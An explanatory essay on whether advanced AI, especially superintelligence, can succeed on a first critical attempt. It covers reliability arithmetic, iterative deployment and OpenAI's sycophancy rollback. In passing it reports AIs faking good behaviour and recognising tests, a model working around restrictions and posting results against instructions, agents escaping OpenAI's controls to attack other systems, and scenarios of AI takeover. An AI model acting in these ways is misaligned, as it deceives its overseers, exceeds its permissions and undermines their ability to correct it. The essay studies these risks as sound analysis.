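# Can advanced AI get new, high-stakes designs right on the first attempt?

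## What counts as a first attempt and when it has to succeed

Engineers usually make a new design work by building it, seeing how it fails and changing it. Some designs can't be fixed this way. If a space probe fails near Mars, for example, nobody can go there to repair it. As AI systems take on more design work, people have begun to ask whether an advanced enough system could get such designs right without failing first, and whether society should insist on it.

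The question applies both to a machine, medicine or material that an AI system has designed and to the AI system itself, especially a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. With the AI system itself, the fear is a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a new alloy cracks, people who still control the laboratory can examine the crack, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong aims might be able to stop anyone from repairing it.

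A *first attempt* is the first full, end-to-end use of a design under real conditions, even if its parts were tested earlier. A *critical attempt* is one whose failure would prevent any further attempt. A *first-of-a-kind* project is one whose design nobody has built and operated before.

### Newness, cost and repair

The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes three separate "curses" on a project: novelty (how new the design is), ruin (how much damage its failure would do) and inaccessibility (whether anyone can correct the failure afterwards). He gives a historical case for each. Talk of "getting it right first time" tends to conflate the three.

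NASA's Mars Observer illustrates the problem of novelty. It launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million, and NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the physics very well, but no test on Earth could reproduce those eleven months.

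The Viking 1 lander could not be fixed because its engineers lost access to it. They knew they could never visit it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and no later update could get through. Yudkowsky's example of ruin is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929. French planners left the Ardennes forest thinly covered because they expected an army to need at least three days to cross it. Germany attacked through the forest in May 1940, and France fell before it could correct the mistake.

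A design can easily have one of these properties without the others. A new toaster is novel, but its maker can build another. The Mars Observer was beyond repair, but NASA went on to send other probes, so its loss was final for the scientists who had staked their careers on it but not for humanity, as Yudkowsky also points out. Parts of a project can also allow repeated attempts when the whole does not. For example, a shoe company can try many shoe designs but still have only one chance to succeed as a company.

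An attempt can be critical without being likely to fail. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives the example of a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. The sip is a critical attempt with respect to the assumption that the bottle contains no poison, and the drinker would learn nothing useful from being wrong, but taking it is still sensible. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get hard technical things right on the first attempt, such as the moon landing, by working first in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. On this account, the worry about AI depends on the further claim that no harmless setting resembles the dangerous one closely enough, which needs its own evidence.

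With AI systems, it is also hard to say when the critical attempt takes place. Carlsmith puts it at the first point when an AI could disempower all humans if it tried, and notes that its developers might not know that point had come. Several systems might reach it together, by coordinating or by each seeking power within the same short period. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single system from ever reaching that point. If they succeed, that particular critical attempt would never happen, but keeping a group of systems from reaching it together looks harder.

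Whether AI can make a design work on the first attempt is a separate question from whether policy should require it. A designer whose work succeeds nine times in ten is more than good enough for toasters, but not nearly good enough for something that could kill everyone. Requiring success on the first attempt amounts to a ban if nobody can achieve it.

### The ball and the cup

John Wentworth, an AI-safety researcher, has run a workshop exercise in succeeding on the first attempt, which he and David Lorell describe in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023). A metal ball will roll down a toy-car ramp and off the edge of a table, and participants must say where on the floor to put a cup so that the ball lands in it. They may measure anything they like and make partial runs, such as rolling the ball down the ramp and catching it at the bottom. But they get only one full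 run, and the rules discourage tests that cover much more than half of it.

About 5 to 15% of participants succeed, and roughly half of those are lucky. One participant left a factor of two out of the simplest possible calculation, and the error happened to give the right answer for the ramp used that day.

People who fail usually do so by relying on calculation. Alison, a character based on real participants, uses the height of the ramp to calculate a speed of 3.4 metres per second and a landing point 0.8 metres out. She then remembers that a rolling ball puts some of its energy into spin. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, correcting for this alone lowers the calculated speed by about 15%. She makes the correction and checks her arithmetic, but the ball still misses. She had noticed earlier that the ramp bends, but had set this aside because she could not see how to calculate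 its effect.

Robert, the character who succeeds, first films a falling ball and confirms that its motion matches the textbook equations. Then he films the ball rolling to the bottom of the ramp and works out its speed from the distance it covers between video frames. The landing distance is d = v × √(2h/g), where v is the speed at which the ball leaves the ramp horizontally, h is the height of the ramp's end above the floor, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ramp's complications (its curve, friction and bending) affect the landing point only through v. Calculating v requires accounting correctly for every loss of energy, while a measured v already includes them all, even those nobody has thought of. Because d is proportional to v, a 5% error in speed moves the landing point by only 5%, or four centimetres in 0.8 metres.

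Only four groups measured the speed, and Wentworth recalls that about half of them succeeded. One group that failed had averaged its measured speed with its calculated one, as a compromise between two members. The ball lands in the same spot every time, so a group that measures carefully needs almost no luck.

One reader of Wentworth and Lorell complained that the solution felt like cheating, because the rules seemed to forbid a run all the way to the ramp's end. The reader also thought that saying outright that the run was allowed would make the task too easy for some people. Asked whether anyone could solve it without that run, Wentworth guessed that it would be much harder. The complaint has some force. Measurement works here because participants may rehearse the messy part of the system, and the part they may not rehearse is simple textbook physics. With the Mars Observer, the unknown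 part was the eleven months of flight, which could not be rehearsed.

### The arithmetic of a single attempt

If a design has k parts that must all work, and each works independently with probability p, the whole design works with probability p^k, which engineers call Lusser's law. With 200 parts that are each 99.5% likely to work, the design has about a 37% chance of working. To raise that chance to 99%, each part would have to be about 99.995% reliable, which is one failure in 20,000.

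The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to AI systems that carry out long tasks. If each stretch of a task carries the same risk of a fatal slip, the success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent that succeeds half the time at one length would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long, and 99% of the time only on tasks about one sixty-ninth as long. For an agent with an even chance at a ten-hour task, 99% reliability would mean tasks of around nine minutes. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual curves of success against task length cannot be used to tell whether it does, because a constant risk within each task, combined with differences in difficulty between tasks,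 can produce the same curve as a declining risk.

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. In AI evaluation, this probability is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026). A method that works only 10% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Much of engineering can tolerate mediocre first attempts because engineers can try again, but this doesn't help with a critical attempt, where n is one.

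Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how much the two kinds of success can differ. They gave AI agents 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not given here | 47.5% |

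Someone who saw only Qwen's best attempts would think it close to mastering the work.

The same figures show that the attempts were not independent. If they had been, a 51.7% success rate per attempt would make the chance of 20 successes in a row about two in a million, and at least one success practically certain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in data from the research non-profit METR. Repeated runs of one system on one task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by a model that assumed independent runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general result. When k attempts with an average success rate of p share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task, the chance that all succeed is at least p^k and the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 1 − (1 −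 p)^k. Retrying therefore does little against a fault that every attempt shares. In the extreme case, where half of all tasks are trivial for a system and half are impossible, its average success rate is 50%, and ten attempts at a randomly chosen task still give only a 50% chance of at least one success.

How high p must be depends on the stakes. If success brings a gain V and failure a loss L, both measured against making no attempt, the attempt is worth making when pV > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(V + L). So p must exceed 50% when the loss equals the gain, and 99% when the loss is 99 times the gain. At 99%, each part of a design with 200 essential parts must again have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of failure.

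Medical decision theory uses the same rule for when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. There, V is the benefit of treating a sick patient and L is the harm of treating a healthy one. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out its derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. They add that few clinicians use the rule because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

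In practice, people disagree mostly about what to count in V and L. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the remaining life expectancy of people now alive, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise it from 40 years to 1,400. Launching would then be worth it at any risk of universal death below about 97%, so p would only have to exceed about 3%. If the gain were 20 years, p would have to exceed two thirds. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this calculation. Adding the loss of all of them to L would raise the threshold for p to very close to 100%.

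### When waiting can raise the odds

The threshold applies to a choice between acting now and never acting, but often it is also possible to test first. Suppose success would gain V and failure would lose 9V, so that the threshold is 90%, and a design has an 80% chance of being sound. Attempting it now has an expected value of 0.8V − 0.2 × 9V, or −V. Suppose also that there is a test that every sound design passes and that catches nine in ten flawed designs. A design that passes has a nearly 98% chance of being sound, and the plan to test and go ahead only after a pass is worth about 0.6V before the cost of the test. The test raises the expected value without improving the design, because it screens out most of the cases in which going ahead would fail.

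Economists call the value of such a delay quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that it arises when a decision is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and there is a chance to learn more before making it. Waiting has no benefit of this kind if it can't reduce that uncertainty.

Delay can also improve the design. The expected value of an attempt is p(V + L) − L, so raising p by some amount adds that amount times V + L. If the loss is 99 times the gain, one more percentage point of reliability adds as much expected value as the entire gain from success. Waiting can therefore make sense even after p has passed the threshold, as long as the improvement adds more value than the delay takes away.

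While a launch is delayed, 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom points out that a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. In his model, both very fast and very slow progress in safety favour an early launch, because further waiting soon becomes unnecessary in the first case and achieves little in the second. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is moderately slow. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety barely improves, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

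People who disagree about first attempts mostly disagree about these quantities. On policy, some people would wait until success is assured. Yudkowsky takes this view of superintelligence because he thinks a failure would kill everyone and nobody yet understands the technology well enough. Supporters of iterative deployment would instead release a technology in steps, so that developers can correct the faults they find at each step before taking the next. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported an intermediate proposal, in which companies in several countries would scale up "slowly and safely" under a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. On ability, some people would trust a superhuman designer to reach a high p through reasoning and simulation, with few or no trials. Others expect experiments to remain necessary however capable the designer becomes, because some of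 the facts that decide whether a design works can only be learned by trying it.

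## The case that superintelligence must be right first time and cannot yet be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case for waiting. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky set out the main difficulties in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He and Soares also wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, critics at the company Mechanize treat the book as the closest thing to a standard version of the case. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky defended one part of the argument, that humanity gets a single attempt.

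The argument assumes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's reasons in *AGI Ruin* are that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so it does not make an AI kind, and that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and to hide its intentions until it is sure of winning. He adds that nobody knows how to give a smarter-than-human system the right goals. The argument about first attempts then has four premises:

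1. Nobody can test an AI that is able to overpower humanity, while it has that ability, without risking everyone's life.
2. All earlier tests are therefore tests of different systems, which could not have overpowered humanity.
3. Engineers seldom succeed on the first attempt across a gap like this, least of all with something they understand poorly.
4. If this attempt fails, nobody will be left to make another.

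Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that building a superintelligence with today's understanding would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nobody should do it.

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success in *AGI Ruin*. He would accept a system powerful enough to be useful that had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas work, and he thinks those ideas might be simple. But he thinks they have neither, because other developers would soon catch up with the first one able to destroy the world. He guesses that five more would do so within two years.

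### Why tests on weaker systems might not be enough

The book divides AI development into two stages, Before and After, according to a definition quoted by a reader in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. In the Before stage, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. In the After stage, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers therefore have to align the AI during the Before stage in a way that still holds once it reaches the After stage.

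The way developers train AI makes it hard for a superintelligence to be right first time. They score a model's outputs and adjust the model towards those that scored well. As Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin*, they can't do this with lethal actions, because the people scoring them would be dead. Training therefore has to happen where mistakes are harmless, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to settings where mistakes are dangerous.

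The book's online supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. Before giving a man absolute power over a country, people might make him mock dictator of his town. But the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky's 2026 post similarly argues that lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

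A test is much less informative if the system being tested can recognise it. In the earlier example, passing a test that caught nine in ten flawed designs raised the chance that a design was sound from 80% to nearly 98%. If flawed systems usually recognised the test and behaved well during it, so that the test caught only one in ten, a pass would raise that chance to only about 82%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, notes in a comment on the post that other branches of engineering don't have this problem. A rocket doesn't try to work out whether it is in a test, so a dummy of the right weight can stand in for the astronaut.

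Other faults may not yet exist in the weaker systems. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the tendency to fake good behaviour to deceive developers, which an AI needs some skill to develop. He guesses that this tendency appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, in which case about half of the problems will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. Developers could also provoke the later problems early and study them in the laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in the real case.

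A good enough theory of how AI systems think might narrow the gap, because developers could use it to put a system into the state it would be in if it really had the chance to take over, and watch what it did. The supplement argues that the theory would itself be untested across the gap, since an AI's thinking may change a good deal as it becomes superintelligent.

Many people reply that AI improves gradually, so there is no sudden jump to get wrong. One commenter on the post disagrees, citing the old fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The commenter argues that testing bombs with a tenth and then two tenths of the yield doesn't make the full-sized bomb safer unless the small explosions would show signs of what the large one will do. An alignment researcher in the discussion of the *non-review* expects such warnings from AI, because systems still too clumsy to hide bad intentions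 perfectly would fail in visible and growing ways long before any could take over.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from earlier systems, but he claims that what they learn will not be enough. Some critics, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought he often treated having only one critical attempt as if it meant that nothing could be learned before it. *AGI Ruin* does allow for gathering "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but it is so gloomy about the uses of that information that the misreading is easy to understand. The 2026 post is clearer, and says that the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without physics and the experience of earlier probes. Yudkowsky also denies wanting developers to work everything out from pure theory.

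### What the three historical cases support

Yudkowsky cites the Viking 1 lander to argue against relying on developers to correct a superintelligence after launching it. Engineers could send the lander corrections until a faulty one destroyed the channel they used to send them. He compares such a channel to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight, so the plane falls if they fail. With AI, the channel is the developers' ability to retrain a system or switch it off. Unlike a space probe, a superintelligence might block that channel on purpose.

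However, Viking 1 was mostly a success as a first attempt. It was the first American craft to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years before the faulty update. The mistake may also have been avoidable. One commenter asked why the engineers hadn't caught it by testing the update on a replica on Earth. Another replied that they had little time, because the lander's type of battery does not recover once it goes completely flat. The case therefore supports the fairly narrow point that a means of repair can itself break.

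Yudkowsky uses the loss of the Mars Observer to answer people who think that science and experience with earlier models will be enough. NASA lost the probe despite its experience with earlier ones, its knowledge of physics, tests in conditions that resembled space, a good quantitative grasp of how the parts behaved, and years of thinking about what might go wrong. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood the Mars Observer, and that the change from a harmless AI to a superintelligence is much larger than the change from a test chamber to space. The loss shows that good understanding and careful tests can fall short, but not how often they do. Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky himself says that aerospace engineers' methods produce probes that succeed more often than not.

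Yudkowsky uses the Maginot Line to argue that a project can have only one chance even when its parts are tried many times. He imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance. The official says that French soldiers will fight German soldiers many times, and that France will survive any single loss. The Germans will cross the border one battalion at a time, so France will learn as they come. Yudkowsky answers that everything France tried, taken together, was a single attempt to survive the war, and that the invasion moved too fast for anyone to learn from its beginning and rebuild the defences.

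His history is weaker here, as several commenters pointed out. He describes the forts as a barrier with a gap that the Germans found. But according to the historian Alan Allport, in an extract in Maxwell School's *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France's Maginot Line* (2025), nobody expected the Line to defeat a German attack by itself. It was meant to steer the attack away from France's industrial heartland and towards Belgium, where the French army would meet it, and it succeeded. The Germans never took the Line by frontal assault, and some of its garrisons held out until early July 1940, after France had signed the armistice. Kevin Passmore's recent history of the Line, reviewed in The Critic's *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, also rejects the belief that the French built it in the wrong place or thought it invulnerable. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line* adds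 that historians now look for the causes of the defeat in the battles in Belgium and the Netherlands.

Yudkowsky also writes that the forts covered France's borders with the countries Germany might cross first, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to fight in Belgium. One commenter wrongly called Eben-Emael, a Belgian fortress, the hardest part of the Maginot Line.

The corrections place the failure in France's wider plan rather than in the forts. French commanders had set aside war games in which the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France had staked the war on one great battle. One commenter explains that the French remembered the years of attrition in the First World War and thought that even a quick defeat would be better. This account fits Yudkowsky's point about projects and parts at least as well as his own version does. It fits less well with the premise that failure leaves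 nobody to try again, because France had allies who were still fighting and was free again within about four years. If a superintelligence defeated all of humanity, there would be no allies left to help.

### How hard is the problem?

Yudkowsky chose three cases that are all failures, so they cannot establish that engineers seldom succeed. That would require counting successes too. As one commenter observed, Germany also had only one attempt at invading France, and its plan worked. In a war, each side only has to do better than the other. An AI's bid for power might also be a single attempt.

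Limiting a contest between two opponents to one round mainly makes the result less predictable. A side with a 70% chance of winning any one round has about an 84% chance of winning a best-of-five match, so the weaker side does better in a single round. The chance of success, p, still depends on the problem, and that is what people disagree about.

Another reader, in the discussion of the *non-review*, argued that one can't estimate p from the gap alone, because things often work in conditions that are new to them. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The gap between Before and After might be like that one, or like the gap between a test chamber and eleven months in space. Deciding between them requires knowing which differences matter to an AI's behaviour, and a historical analogy can't settle that. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whose earlier criticism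 of Yudkowsky came up in the comments, described the remaining disagreement as one about quantities. He expects that work on weaker systems could lower the risk substantially, and he found nothing in the 2026 post to change his estimate.

Kokotajlo largely agrees with Yudkowsky, but he would give developers about a two-thirds chance of getting a single critical attempt right if the only thing hindering them were the usual over-optimism about their own projects. He expects several critical attempts, however, because each generation of AI will build the next. If two independent attempts each had a two-thirds chance, both would succeed only 44% of the time. He also allows for poor understanding, secrecy between companies and, above all, the race to be first, and puts the chance of failure at perhaps 80% or 90% if companies carry on with their present plans. These figures are one person's judgement.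 In his estimate, the chance of failure rises from one third to 80% or more mostly because of the number of attempts and the conditions in which companies would make them, and people could change some of those conditions.

A Lawfare review of the book likewise concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, tries to answer the first question by comparing the work and progress on alignment so far with what other large projects had achieved after similar effort. It concludes that, on its author's forecast of AI progress, researchers will very likely not finish in time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, however, reports that fewer people who work on AI safety now expect to have to get alignment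 right first time.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the stakes. The analogies don't establish that p is close to zero, which it would have to be for the claim that everyone *will* die. But the case against building a superintelligence yet requires only that p be below the threshold set by the stakes. If that threshold is 99%, even Kokotajlo's two-thirds chance for a single attempt is far too low. Someone who counted only the people now alive, as Bostrom did, and accepted his figures might launch at two thirds without hesitation. So two people could agree about every technical point and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

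### Engineers who refuse, and the call for a prohibition

Yudkowsky himself bases his very low p more on how poorly people understand AI than on the gap itself. He argues that engineers in dangerous fields succeed largely because they turn down projects they don't know how to do. A nuclear engineer, for example, would refuse to build a reactor that relied on plain water alone to absorb neutrons. Water also slows neutrons, which helps sustain the chain reaction, and it carries away heat and can boil. It is hard to add or remove quickly, whereas a control rod can stop a reactor at once.

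Yudkowsky's other example is an aerospace engineer asked to make a highly contagious virus that cures ageing. NASA's methods work for probes but would not help here, because they start from a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and most of the effort goes into keeping surprises from spoiling it. Nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody has one for superintelligence either, and that scientists understand ageing much better than the inner workings of today's AI models. A careful engineer would therefore refuse to build a superintelligence, without needing to see one fail first.

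This rule is hard to dispute for irreversible projects. It also doesn't require estimating p, since an engineer who can't explain why a design should work has no basis for claiming 99%. It is less clear whether the rule applies to AI. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would. He concedes that it would be politer to compare them to the metallurgists who made good alloys long before anyone could explain their crystal structure. Metallurgists made a lot of progress by trial and error, but they could ruin a lot of metal and keep trying.

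The policy drawn from this argument has changed since 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could not simply decide against building AGI, and that if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the danger unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. He argued that the first developers to align a powerful AI would have to use it to take some very large action that stopped everyone else from building a dangerous one. MIRI's more recent view, quoted by a commenter on *The Problem*, is that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence at all. In April 2026, Yudkowsky published the essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

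A much wider group had by then called for something similar. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the appeal on 22 October. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

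The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The reported result doesn't support that claim, because people can dislike the lack of regulation without opposing the race.

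Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. How much this differs from a ban in practice depends on how soon anyone could meet the statement's conditions. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a ban would also have to work the first time, because if responsible companies stopped and a hostile government carried on in secret, the companies might not be able to catch up.

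The statement does not specify what evidence should produce the consensus. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about testing, nobody could get that evidence by trying out a superintelligence, so scientists would have to reach agreement from theory and experiments on weaker systems.

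## The case for deploying in steps and learning from failures

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people will have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he expects them to learn a great deal before then. Researchers can already build small models that go wrong in instructive ways. They also have standards for understanding a model's inner workings, and they know they don't yet meet them. They can do this kind of work by trial and error.

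Christiano worries about incentives. An aircraft maker whose planes crash has to fix them before anyone will buy more. Nothing forces AI developers to solve alignment before pushing ahead, and they have no clear way to tell which of their small failures resemble the dangerous one. He concluded that having a single critical attempt makes the problem far harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

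Sam Marks argued in a comment on Christiano's post that talk of a "first critical try" understates how much people can learn from attempts that aren't critical. For example, AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, and researchers could then study deception in systems they can still catch.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that nobody would trust an AI with important decisions until it had done well at less important ones, so a system with badly wrong goals would fail early, while the stakes were low. They want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. Their argument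 is persuasive for hospitals and banks but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

OpenAI has made iterative deployment its official policy. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), the company explains that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers could then prepare only by treating harmless systems as if they were dangerous, which OpenAI says is why it at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. In that case, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

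The policy has limits. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and accepts that the risks of some future model might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed instead of the model itself.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so its earlier caution differed less from its newer policy than the statement implies.

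### What each step needs

In iterative deployment, developers release a system to a few users and monitor it. When they find a fault, they withdraw the system or restore an older version, fix the fault, and then release the system more widely.

A limited release only helps if the rest of the world can survive and repair the worst damage the system could do in the hands of its first few users. Access to a chatbot is easy to restrict, but a contagious virus can spread from a single patient.

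Monitoring can reveal a fault only if it occurs in the conversations developers check. If a fault occurs in a fraction f of conversations, developers must check about 3/f conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That means 30,000 conversations for a fault that occurs once in 10,000, and three million for one that occurs once in a million. A small release therefore limits the damage but can miss rare faults. Someone must also recognise the fault, which is difficult if the system is hiding it. Even then, monitoring finds a fault only after at least one failure.

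Rollback requires an older version that still works and developers who can still restore it. They also have to act faster than the fault spreads. If the fault's reach doubles every d days and the developers take T days to notice and stop it, its reach grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). A ten-day response lets it grow 32-fold if it doubles every two days, and about a thousandfold if it doubles daily.

Before the wider release, developers also need some reason to think the correction will work for more people and new uses, because otherwise they are repeating the first test with more at stake.

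### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI went through most of this cycle in less than a week. An update had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

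OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the update. The model generally did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the experts who try out each model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the good results from the tests and the user trial.

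The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about five to correct it fully. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

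Supporters of iteration can fairly count this as a success. Real use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI quickly restored the old version, which still worked. But the limited release, which should have protected most users, did not reveal the problem. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

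OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. The new tests should help with sycophancy, but they would do little to catch a fault that nobody has thought of. Acting on testers' impressions may be more useful for such faults, since the testers had sensed a problem they had no measure for.

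### A more cautious release, and a slower disclosure

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI took more care with a model that can work alone for very long periods, starting with limited, monitored internal use. The model sometimes worked around restrictions that had made earlier models give up, and the existing tests had not revealed this. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. Because each action could look acceptable even when the sequence was not, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions and can pause the work.

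OpenAI then reran a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This was much closer to the ideal, because OpenAI found the faults before it gave many people access. Even so, the model had posted research results on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it and started using the idea. The results were harmless and even useful, but if they had been dangerous, restoring an older model would not have undone their release.

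Other faults took much longer to become public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) gives a timeline of AI agents that escaped OpenAI's controls. The agents began to escape in May 2026 and were attacking other companies' systems by July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and in August a METR investigation showed that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied. OpenAI may have noticed the problem before disclosing it, but other developers and governments can't learn from a failure until they hear about it.

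Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worries that within six to twelve months, equally misaligned and more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident was the kind of early, survivable failure that Marks hoped researchers would learn from, but if Amodei is right, such failures may not stay survivable for long.

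### Whether a critical attempt has to happen

The case for iteration would be much stronger if people could avoid a critical attempt. Carlsmith places that attempt at the point where AI could disempower all humans. He calls such power a *decisive strategic advantage* and distinguishes four ways AIs could have it, counting copies of an AI as a single AI if they share the same goals.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | How people might avoid it |
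|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Spread power widely and strengthen defences, so that no single AI could win |
| Coordination | A group of AIs tries together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Very hard, because cutting off communication between AIs would not be enough |
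| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

The measures that prevent a unilateral advantage can make a coordination advantage more likely. For example, keeping out a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender. The more society relies on such defenders, the more power AIs would have if they all worked together. Carlsmith suggests instead using AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, other technology whose safety people can check, and more human work. He still thinks some group of AIs will probably gain a coordination advantage if development continues unabated.

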